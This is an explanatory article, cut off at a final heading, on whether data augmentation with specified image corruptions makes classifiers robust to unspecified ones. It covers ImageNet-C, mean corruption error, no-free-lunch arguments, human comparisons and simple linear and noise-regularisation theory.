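# Does training on specified perturbations make a model robust to unspecified ones?

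## What the question asks and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cockatoo" or "fire engine". Nearly all good classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training on labelled examples sets the values of these parameters. The best-known collection of examples is ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 for testing. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures it classifies correctly.

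Pictures in everyday use are often worse than those in the test set because of camera shake, fog or file compression. A perturbation is a change to an input that leaves its correct answer the same, and a corruption is a perturbation that arises without an adversary. Corruptions can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. The obvious remedy is to alter some of the training pictures in the same ways and train on those too, but developers can only do this for alterations they have thought of. Much research has examined whether this training also helps with alterations they did not anticipate.

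### One picture under noise, blur and fog

A classifier receives an ImageNet photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, a large white parrot, as a grid of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each scaled to between 0 and 1. ImageNet-C is the most widely used set of test corruptions. The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of its code, which specifies how each corruption changes these numbers.

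Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every value, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and clips the results to the range 0 to 1. The curve's standard deviation sets the severity and ranges from 0.08 at the mildest of five levels to 0.38 at the harshest. Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a short line at a random angle, so the feathers smear in one direction. Fog adds a multiple of a random cloud pattern to all three colours and then scales everything back down. For a picture whose brightest value is 1, this shrinks the original values to 40% of their size at the mildest level and 25% at the harshest.

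Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, ran this cockatoo through a classifier. When they scattered salt-and-pepper specks over it at the middle severity, the bird stayed plainly visible, but the classifier's answer changed to "American egret", another white bird. Motion blur left the answer unchanged. Over the whole ImageNet test set, the same classifier's accuracy fell as follows, from 70% on clean pictures:

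| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 54% | 45% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Motion blur | 57% | 48% | 34% | 20% | 14% |
| Fog | 56% | 52% | 46% | 40% | 28% |

The classifier is unusual because it sits on top of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, and passes every decision through 2,048 visual "concepts" so that people can inspect its reasons. Two other designs in the same paper scored 3 to 10 points higher at the harshest severity, but the corruptions had the same order of difficulty, so the shape of the decline is more informative than its exact level. The three corruptions reduce performance by about the same amount at severity 1 and by very different amounts at severity 5. Severity numbers rank the strengths of a single corruption, so fog at level 4 is not necessarily as hard as noise at level 4.

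### The training objective and the deployment error

The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on an example. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct category. For a picture of a cockatoo, a probability of 0.9 for "cockatoo" gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Each training step computes the average loss on a small batch of pictures and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers this average. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

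Data augmentation changes what goes into the batch. Developers alter a training picture at random and keep its label, so a grainy cockatoo is still "cockatoo". Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, did this with Gaussian noise on half of each batch and left the other half clean, in order to preserve clean accuracy. For an arbitrary list of alterations, the quantity that training tries to make small is

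$$R_A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(a(x)),\,y\big)$$

The formula gives the average loss $\ell$ of the classifier $f$, with parameters $\theta$, over pictures $x$ with labels $y$ drawn from the data $D$, after applying to each picture a transformation $a$ drawn from the specified set $A$. This set can include a transformation that leaves the picture unchanged, which accounts for the clean half of the batch. The other members are the specified perturbations.

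Once the classifier is in use, its pictures arrive through some other set of transformations, $C$, which the developers do not control. The deployment error is the same average with $C$ in place of $A$:

$$R_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(c(x)),\,y\big)$$

For deployment, one normally counts mistakes, so $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $R_C$ is an error rate. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as the corresponding accuracy, $1 - R_C$. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that the training data contain none of the corruptions in $C$. $C$ specifies how often each corruption occurs as well as which corruptions occur,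 so a classifier that fails in fog has a low deployment error in a desert and a high one on a foggy northern coast.

The formulas for $R_A$ and $R_C$ use the same pictures, labels and parameters, and differ only in where the transformations come from. If $C$ is the same as $A$, a low $R_A$ on new pictures means a low $R_C$. If the two sets have nothing in common, any connection between $R_A$ and $R_C$ has to come from how the network has learned to cope with $A$. Whatever lets it ignore grain may also let it ignore sleet, or it may have learned only about grain. A gain on a type of perturbation outside the training list (an unspecified perturbation) that comes from training on the list is called transfer.

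### Four grades of novelty

Papers often call a test corruption "unseen", but the word can mean very different things. Suppose developers train on Gaussian noise with standard deviations up to 0.18.

The smallest change from training is a *fresh sample*, which is Gaussian noise at a trained strength with new random numbers drawn from the same distribution. A *new severity* is the same noise at an untrained strength, such as 0.38. A *similar type* is generated differently but looks much the same, such as speckle noise, in which brighter pixels tend to receive larger random changes. Fog is an *unlike type* for a model trained only on noise. Strictly, only similar and unlike types are unspecified perturbations, and success on a similar type is weak evidence of success on an unlike one.

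It is hard to tell whether a test corruption is similar to the training augmentations, because its name does not settle the matter. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten categories. They used various augmentations, none of which was motion blur, and then tested the classifiers on motion blur. Augmentations that changed colours did not help, but those that moved or warped the picture helped a lot, probably because the training recipe overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and a few overlaid, shifted copies look like a blurred picture.

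Mintun and colleagues measured the resemblance between transformations using the average change each one causes in a trained network's activations. They used this measure to select the corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar, a test set meant to differ from the usual one. The measure is reasonable but imperfect. It placed blue sample noise far from impulse noise, although the two are conceptually similar, and Mintun and colleagues call this a possible failure of the measure.

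### Why an adversary is a separate case

Fog is the same fog whichever classifier receives the picture. An adversarial perturbation is one that somebody computes in order to make a particular model fail, and it calls for a different formula, with a maximum where the average over transformations used to be:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

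Here $S$ is the threat model, the set of perturbations that the developers assume an attacker can use. It commonly contains every change whose total size stays under some small limit. If a classifier labels a picture correctly under 999 of 1,000 possible changes, its average error on that picture is 0.1%, but its worst-case error is 100% because the attacker will pick the one change that causes a mistake.

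The size of the change needed to fool a classifier depends heavily on how the change is chosen. Rusak and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, and increased the Gaussian noise on each test picture until the classifier got it wrong. They measured the size of the change as the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all the pixel values, and the median was 39.0. With noise from a small network that they had trained to confuse this classifier, the median fell to 16.2. Attacks computed separately for each picture needed far smaller changes. At a size of 0.12, they cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 75.2% to 41.1%.

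A low worst-case error guarantees a low average error over the same set $S$, because no perturbation in $S$ can do more damage than the worst one. But dense fog changes a picture by far more than the small limits that usually define $S$ allow, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations against the model as it learns, therefore raises the question of whether robustness within $S$ transfers to perturbations outside it.

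### ImageNet-C and its rule

Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019 to stop researchers from choosing their own corruptions and reporting the ones that made their results look good. It applies 15 types of corruption, grouped into four categories, at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each image. Each category also has one extra type for use during development. A companion set, CIFAR-10-C, does the same for CIFAR-10.

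| Category | Test types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Networks should not train on the corruptions in the test set. If $A$ included those 15 types, the benchmark would be trivial, because it would only measure performance on new samples of corruptions the network had trained on. Training on other distortions is allowed, as are routine augmentations such as cropping and mirroring. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask anyone who does train on the test types to disclose it. In the same spirit, Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets wherever a model's training had included a corruption from the test.

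The rule excludes only the specific test corruptions, however, so training can still include operations that closely resemble them. Rusak and colleagues point to an example in AugMix, a well-known augmentation method. AugMix leaves out contrast, brightness and several other operations to separate training from test, but it keeps "posterize", which reduces the number of colour levels and leaves marks much like those of JPEG compression. The four extra corruption types are also weak tests of novelty, since Mintun and colleagues judge them perceptually similar to the main 15. *BIRD* (2025), for instance, trains its "teacher" models on the main types and then measures "generalized robustness" on the extra four. This is a reasonable way to measure robustness to similar types, but it isn't evidence about dissimilar ones.

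Training on pictures from the web has since weakened the rule in another way. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, LAION, and easily found blurred, noisy and compressed pictures that resemble ImageNet-C. A developer who trains on web data can obey the rule to the letter and still have most of the test types in the training set. (Having them there is no guarantee of robustness, to be clear. The classifier in the first table rests on a model trained on web pictures, and it still fell to 5% under heavy noise.)

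### Mean corruption error

A plain average over the 15 types would mix hard corruptions with easy ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early and much weaker network. If $E_f(c,s)$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_f(c) = \frac{E_f(c,1) + E_f(c,2) + \dots + E_f(c,5)}{E_{\text{AlexNet}}(c,1) + E_{\text{AlexNet}}(c,2) + \dots + E_{\text{AlexNet}}(c,5)}$$

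The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction. Here is a small example with two types and invented error rates, in percent:

| | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, AlexNet | 55 | 70 | 85 | 92 | 98 | 400 |
| Noise, new model | 30 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 280 |
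| Brightness, AlexNet | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 250 |
| Brightness, new model | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 150 |

The new model's corruption error is 280/400, or 70%, on noise and 150/250, or 60%, on brightness, so its mCE is 65%. On the same pictures, its ordinary average error over the ten cells is 43%, so its accuracy is 57%.

Dividing by AlexNet's error gives more weight to improvements on the corruptions that AlexNet handled best. AlexNet averages 88.6% error on Gaussian noise and 56.5% on brightness, so reducing a model's error by one percentage point lowers its corruption error by 1.1 points for noise and 1.8 for brightness.

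A model can also get a better mCE through better clean accuracy alone. To account for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error from its corrupted errors before the division. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% is far better than AlexNet's, but its relative score is 105.0%. It made fewer mistakes in total, but corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's.

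### Scores that do not compare

Papers report ImageNet-C results as accuracy, error or mCE. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues report an mCE of 76.7% and an accuracy of 39.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A reader who mistook the mCE for an error rate would put the accuracy at 23.3%, about 16 points too low.

Some discrepancies remain after converting accuracy to error. An accuracy of 39.2% is an error of 60.8%, but Mintun and colleagues report 58.1% for their own ResNet-50. They trained it themselves, and they applied the corruptions in memory instead of loading the published files, which have some extra JPEG compression. The benchmark's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, strongly recommend the published files for this reason. The 2.7-point gap is larger than the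 2.2-point gain that Rusak and colleagues list for one modified version of the network.

Researchers also use different severities. *SwordBench* (2026) omits severity 5 because the damage often hides the object, whereas *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5. For the related task of labelling every pixel in a street scene, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) uses only severity 3 and reports the worst corruption instead of the average. An average over all 15 types can hide that a method helps with noise but does harm on other types, so the benchmark's instructions are to check the results type by type. The safest comparison is between a method and the untreated baseline in the same paper, on the same files, one corruption at a time.

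## Theory: why the possible perturbations cannot all be listed

If developers could train on every perturbation, none would be unspecified and nobody would need transfer. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) argues that this is not feasible because the space of possible distortions is "literally unlimited", in theory and in practice. Strictly speaking, the space is limited for digital pictures. Training on all of it is still not feasible, but that matters less than it seems to.

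### Counting the possible changes

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. An 8-bit file stores each number as one of 256 levels, so the number of different pictures is

$$256^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{362{,}507}$$

Whatever fog, a scratched lens or an attacker does to a photograph of a cockatoo, the file that reaches the classifier is one of these. The space is therefore finite, but nobody could work through it. (The observable universe contains something like $10^{80}$ atoms.)

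Most of those pictures look like television static, so the set that matters may be smaller. Suppose developers care only about changes that move each of the 150,528 numbers up or down by at most a small amount. These changes form a box with one dimension per number. The developers could check the box by halving it in every dimension and testing one change from each piece. Halving a square in both dimensions gives four pieces and halving a cube in all three gives eight, so even this very coarse check would require $2^{150,528}$ tests, or about $10^{45,313}$.

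In practice developers list types of corruption, and a short program for "fog" covers an enormous number of pictures. The 15 types in ImageNet-C at five severities make only 75 settings. But corruptions combine. A photograph taken from a moving car in fog and then saved as a JPEG has three of them, and their order matters, because blurring a compressed picture smooths out the compression marks while compressing a blurred one adds new marks. Three different types in order, each at one of five severities, give

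$$(15 \times 14 \times 13) \times 5^3 = 341{,}250$$

combinations. Two types give 5,250, and four give more than 20 million. A single pass over ImageNet's training photographs in all 341,250 versions would take about 437 billion pictures, and that only recombines 15 types that already have names.

### Photographs cannot be listed either

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary photographs. Nobody has listed every possible picture of a cockatoo, and 1.28 million training examples are a tiny fraction of the $10^{362,507}$ possible images. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on those examples classifies about three quarters of new photographs correctly. The size of a space is therefore a poor guide to whether a sample from it is enough to train on. That depends on whether the members of the space have something in common that a model can learn from the sample.

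One remedy can work against infinitely many perturbations that have something in common and still fail against others. For example, a classifier might begin by replacing each block of 8 by 8 pixels with its average. If noise adds an independent random number with mean zero to every pixel, averaging 64 of them divides the noise's standard deviation by eight. This works for Gaussian noise, uniform noise and infinitely many other distributions, and the designer does not have to name any of them. It does not work against fog, because fog brightens neighbouring pixels together and averaging does not remove that shared change.

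Experiments are needed to determine whether a network trained on one perturbation in a family learns the remedy shared by the whole family. Early results were discouraging. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than chance on uniform noise, although the two look very similar to people.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A more general argument against broad robustness would apply even to a short list of perturbations. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, first proved the no-free-lunch theorem for learning from labelled examples. Under this theorem, every learning algorithm does equally well on cases outside its training data when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

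Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner tries six kinds and has to predict the other two. Those two can turn out in four ways:

| True answers for the two untried kinds | Errors if the learner predicts "tasty, tasty" |
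|---|---|
| tasty, tasty | 0 |
| tasty, not tasty | 1 |
| not tasty, tasty | 1 |
| not tasty, not tasty | 2 |

The average is one error in two predictions. Any other prediction gives the same four error counts in a different order, so if all four outcomes are equally likely, no learner does better on average than guessing by coin flip. This holds even if all six bowls tasted so far were delicious. If we replace the six bowls with clean photographs and the other two with foggy ones, it seems that nothing a classifier learns from the clean photographs can help with the foggy ones.

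The problem is the assumption that every labelling of the untried cases is equally likely. Past examples then carry no information about those cases, so, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The assumption would also rule out recognising new *clean* photographs, which classifiers do routinely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert himself writes that nobody should read the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution over problems. But he warns that showing the real distribution is not uniform does not, by itself, show which algorithm suits it.

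The theorem's equal weighting does not hold for perturbations, because a perturbation by definition leaves the label unchanged. A foggy image of a cockatoo must have the same label as the clear image, whereas under equal weighting its label would be random.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim, that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every learner has to favour some patterns over others. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that neural networks favour the right ones for a wide range of real problems. They measure the complexity of a dataset by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Almost all randomly labelled datasets are about as complex as they could be, but real ones compress well, and neural networks also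 favour simple patterns. Even networks designed for pictures could learn from tables of airline delays that the researchers had rearranged as images. This is a good reason to expect some generalisation, but it is not a result about corruptions, and a simple rule that fits every training picture may still fail on foggy ones.

### People as a proof of possibility

Geirhos and colleagues raise the no-free-lunch objection in a footnote and answer it with their human data. They are interested only in distorted natural pictures, which are a narrow part of all possible inputs, and people do well on many of these. Their observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The observers scored 88.5% on undistorted colour pictures and between 46% and 79% on six heavy distortions, including noise, blur, very low contrast and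 a 90-degree rotation. The observers had certainly never seen many of these exact distortions before.

However, adults might have met similar distortions over decades of looking at things. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, therefore tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, most of them on salt-and-pepper noise or a warping distortion. The youngest group, aged 4 to 6, knew fewer of the categories and recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, against 97% for adults. But relative to their scores on undistorted pictures, these children's accuracy fell about as much under distortion as adults' did.

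Huber and colleagues also estimated how many pictures the children had seen. They counted every eye movement to a new point as a new picture, which surely overestimates the number, and arrived at about 779 million for a 13- to 15-year-old. The only network in the comparison that was similarly robust for its amount of training had processed 7.2 billion. Evolution may explain some of the children's robustness, and the study covers only two kinds of distortion. Still, the results make long exposure to distorted pictures an unlikely explanation for human robustness.

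Models have since caught up with humans on some tests of this sort. Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions meant to be rare even in web-scale training data, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers. So a system can be robust to many perturbations that nobody listed. Neither result shows that training on a list of perturbations is the way to achieve this robustness.

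### Deciding what counts as a perturbation

Any list of perturbations must also be limited to changes that leave the correct answer the same, and whether an answer stays the same depends on both the change and the task. For example, a photo of a cockatoo still shows a cockatoo when turned upside down, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9.

Data augmentation keeps the original label even when the alteration changes the correct one. If a transformation in the training set $A$ turns a 6 into a 9, minimising $R_A$ teaches the classifier to call that 9 a 6.

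A natural rule is to allow every change up to a certain size. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give an example of how this fails in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They turn a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of digits, into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels. If the rule allows changes to 20 pixels, a classifier that gives the same answer after every allowed change must call the 5 a 3. Lowering the limit to 19 excludes this 5, but it also excludes many harmless changes. For example, sliding the 3 a few pixels sideways changes far more than 20 pixels but leaves it a 3, so no limit on the number of changed pixels can allow the slide and exclude the 5.

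Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple through a change of size 19, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values. Random noise of that size is barely visible. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is larger, at about 31 (0.08 times the square root of 150,528, ignoring clipping), so a size limit that allows this noise would also allow the pineapple.

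A different measure of perturbation size would fix this only if it placed every picture closer to all pictures of its own category than to any picture of another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Given the measure, one could classify every new picture correctly by storing one labelled example per category and using the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides the measure, with a distance of 0 between two pictures that get the same label and 1 between two that don't.

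The same reasoning applies to a complete list. If developers could look up whether any picture is a valid alteration of a stored cockatoo, they would already have a perfect cockatoo classifier and no reason to train one. Partial lists are still possible, since a person can see that mild blur nearly always leaves the correct label unchanged. But this gets harder to judge as severity rises. People score about 46% on heavy noise, so the original label may no longer be correct for every picture, yet the benchmark takes its labels from the original photographs.

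### When a classifier ignores too much

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that ignore changes that matter, a failure they call excessive invariance. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that classifiers react to changes that don't matter.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. For each picture, it computes 1,000 category scores and many other numbers that do not affect its decision. They combined the scores from one picture with the other numbers from a second picture and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second picture but had exactly the first picture's scores for all 1,000 categories. An attack on an ordinary ResNet-152 produced nearly the same effect, so the reversible design was not the cause.

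Training against too broad a set of changes can make this worse. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model that was proven to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand, within that limit, to make them look like other digits. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The model agreed with the judges on only 12% of the 50. It kept its original answers, as the proof guaranteed, even though the edits had changed the correct ones.

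An undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the successful edits that changed a limited number of pixels, while five models built for robustness agreed on between 27% and 58%. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, presumably because these don't change which digit an image shows, but models trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended one. All of these measurements come from handwritten digits, because no ImageNet model at the time was robust enough for the test to be informative.

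### Perturbation types as data points

If nobody can list every perturbation, developers can only hope that training on some types will make a model robust to the rest. Mintun and colleagues propose treating corruption robustness as a second learning problem on top of the ordinary one, with augmentations as its training set and test corruptions as its test set. Each type of transformation is one data point in this problem, no matter how many images developers apply it to.

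If each type of corruption counts as one data point, the datasets are tiny. ImageNet-C contains 3.75 million corrupted images but only 15 types of corruption, and several augmentation methods train on combinations of around ten basic operations. In ordinary machine learning, anyone with so little data would tune the method on one part and keep another for the final test. Mintun and colleagues ask for the same split between transformations, with those used for tuning dissimilar to those used for testing.

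Their own results show how much a few types can matter. AutoAugment, an augmentation recipe found by automated search, lowered the average error on the ten types of ImageNet-C-bar from 57.7% to 55.7%. Repeated training runs differed by only about 0.3 points, so variation between runs seems unlikely to explain the gain. But without two of the types, blue sample noise and checkerboard, the errors are 57.4% and 57.3%, so almost none of the gain remains. If the ten types were a random sample of all corruptions, the spread of AutoAugment's gains across them would imply a standard error of about 1.6 points on the 2-point gain. Reducing that uncertainty would require more corruption types rather than more photographs.

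Newer benchmarks include more types of perturbation. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures on 49 types in 133 settings, which is still a small sample. The hardest cases can't be reliably chosen by eye, because mild spatial distortions often harmed performance more than corruptions that looked severe. The types in any benchmark are also not a random sample. People choose them, often several from one family, so four kinds of blur provide less evidence than four independent data points.

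Mintun and colleagues are nonetheless fairly hopeful about broad training. They found that models generalise among similar transformations, and that adding many dissimilar augmentations raised the error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it. A developer may therefore not need to train on every perturbation, only on something similar to each one that will turn up, though nobody knows how many perturbations that would take.

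## Theory: when training on one set protects against another

If developers only need to train on something similar to each perturbation that will turn up, how similar does it have to be? The simplest answer treats similarity as a distance between pictures.

### A guarantee from distance

Take one photograph $x$ of a cockatoo, with label $y$. Let $A(x)$ be all the versions of it that the specified perturbations can produce, and $U(x)$ all the versions that the unspecified ones can produce. Suppose that the classifier's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two pictures, and that every picture in $U(x)$ lies within a distance $d$ of some picture in $A(x)$. For any unspecified picture $u$, let $s$ be the nearest specified one. Then

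$$\ell(f(u),y)\;\le\;\ell(f(s),y)+L\,d\;\le\;\max_{a\in A(x)}\ell(f(a),y)+L\,d$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $u$ and $s$ are at most $d$ apart, and the right-hand one holds because $s$ is a specified picture. This is true for every unspecified picture $u$, so the worst unspecified loss exceeds the worst specified loss by at most $L$ times $d$.

The guarantee assumes only that the unspecified set stays within $d$ of the specified one, whether fog, a scratched lens or an attacker produced the pictures. But with distance measured in pixel values, it is nearly useless for an ordinary classifier. Attacks of size 0.12 roughly halved the accuracy of a ResNet-50. If one of these attacks lowers the probability of the correct category from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss rises by 0.59, so $L$ is at least 4.9. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C moves a picture by about 31. For a classifier trained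 only on clean pictures, the guaranteed limit on the increase in loss from this noise would be about 150, while guessing at random among 1,000 categories gives a loss of only 6.9. The guarantee is useful only if the classifier is less sensitive or the distance measure puts the unspecified pictures closer to the specified ones.

### What an average hides

The guarantee starts from the *worst* specified loss, whereas ordinary data augmentation minimises the average, which can be low even when some samples have a high loss. A loss of 0.02 means a probability of 0.98 for the correct category, but the average is also 0.02 if 5% of the training samples have a loss of 0.4 and the rest have none (0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02). It would also be about 0.02 if 0.4% of the samples had a loss of 4.6 and the rest had none, and a loss of 4.6 means a probability of only 0.01 for the correct category.

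Suppose the neglected 5% are the heavily blurred samples, and the unspecified perturbation is smearing that resembles heavy blur. The guarantee for smearing must then start from a loss of at least 0.4, because the 0.02 mostly describes pictures that look nothing like smeared ones. Adversarial training avoids this within its threat model, as long as its attacks find the worst perturbations.

### Two features with the same information

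Training on a perturbation can also make a model *worse* on another one. A linear model with two inputs is enough to show this.

Suppose a program reduces each picture to a colour score and a shape score. On clean pictures, both scores equal the target $y$, which is 1 for a cockatoo and −1 for anything else. The model predicts $a$ times the colour score plus $b$ times the shape score, so any weights with $a+b=1$ fit the clean data perfectly. Training by small steps from zero changes both weights equally, because the scores are identical, so both weights end at one half. This is also the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest $a^2+b^2$.

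Now add random noise with mean zero and variance $v$ to the colour score during training. The average squared error becomes

$$(a+b-1)^2 + a^2 v$$

Both terms are zero only if $a=0$ and $b=1$, so all the weight moves to shape, however small $v$ is. Colour noise then has no effect, so the model is fully robust to the specified perturbation.

If new noise of variance $v$ then reaches the shape score, it increases the loss by $b^2v$. This increase was $v/4$ under the even split and is now $v$, so training on one perturbation has made another four times as harmful.

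| Noise in training | Weight on colour | Weight on shape | Cost of new colour noise | Cost of new shape noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | v/4 | v/4 |
| Colour only | 0 | 1 | 0 | v |
| Both, independently | just under 1/2 | just under 1/2 | about v/4 | about v/4 |

Independent noise of equal variance $v$ on both scores restores the even split, because the error is then $(a+b-1)^2+(a^2+b^2)v$, which is symmetric in $a$ and $b$. Each weight is $1/(2+v)$, or 0.476 for $v=0.1$.

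The colour training makes the model immune to unspecified noise that affects colour, even in a new form, but the model can no longer fall back on colour when the noise affects shape. Noise that lowers both scores by $v$, as fog might, also lowers their weighted sum by $v$ under any weights that add up to one, so moving weight from one score to the other can't help.

### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

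The term $a^2v$ is an instance of a general result. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that training with small input noise has the same effect as training on clean inputs with a penalty on the network's sensitivity. For a network with outputs $y_k$ and inputs $x_i$, noise of variance $\eta^2$ on every input turns the usual squared error $E$ into

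$$\tilde E = E+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_k\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Each derivative is the rate at which an output changes as one input changes. (The penalty has a factor of one half because Bishop's $E$ does.) In the linear model, the derivatives are the weights $a$ and $b$.

The derivation approximates the output at a noisy input by the output at the clean input, plus the noise times the derivative, plus a curvature term. When the error is squared and averaged, the terms with a single factor of noise disappear because the noise has mean zero. The squared derivatives remain, along with a term that multiplies curvature by the network's error. To the order of the approximation, this term vanishes because the network's output at the minimum is the average target for that input, so its errors average to zero. For a loss closer to the one classifiers use,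 Bishop obtained a similar penalty that gives sensitivity more weight where the network is nearly certain.

This explains how training on noise can help against perturbations unrelated to noise. Once all the derivatives are small, any small change to the picture has little effect. The same reasoning explains the failure in the example, where the training noise was added to only one input and so penalised only one derivative.

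The result requires noise that is small, has mean zero, is uncorrelated between inputs and has the same variance on all of them. It also assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to get close to the best possible fit. Derivatives at a clean picture describe the network only near that picture, so for transfer the unspecified perturbation must also be small, and dense fog is far too large.

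### Shifts in directions the training missed

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study linear prediction with any number of inputs. Their training data come from several environments, each of which shifts the inputs in certain directions. If the test shifts lie in directions that the training shifts covered, or in combinations of them, the training data determine how badly any model could do. If not, the worst case includes an extra cost of

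$$\gamma'\,\big(C_{\ker}+\lVert R^\top\beta\rVert\big)^2$$

where $\gamma'$ is the strength of the shift in the new directions and $\lVert R^\top\beta\rVert$ is the size of the weights that the model puts on them. $C_{\ker}$ is the largest effect these directions could really have on the target, which the training data can't reveal. This cost grows in proportion to $\gamma'$, and when $\gamma'$ is large the best model puts no weight on the new directions at all.

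In this theory, shifting an input can change the correct answer, but a perturbation by definition can't, so $C_{\ker}$ is zero for perturbations and only the model's own weights matter. In the two-feature example, training on colour noise leaves a weight of 1 on shape, so shape noise of strength $v$ adds $v$ × 1² to the error, as before.

Kostin and colleagues also tested the idea on gene-activity data. They predicted one gene's activity from three others, training on ordinary cells plus cells in which experimenters had switched off one of the three. Existing robust methods did best when the test cells had the same gene switched off as in training. As the share of test cells with a different gene switched off grew, these methods fell further behind an estimator that accounts for unseen directions.

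Linear models may still make neural networks look more robust than they are. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that small nonlinear networks can learn background features even when these are uncorrelated with the label, and then fail when the background shifts, while linear networks in the same setting do not. This happens because a nonlinear unit tends to be more active for one category than the other, so each training step that strengthens a useful feature also strengthens the background features that appeared with it. A real network may therefore be sensitive to perturbations of features it never needed for the task.

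### A bound for unforeseen attacks

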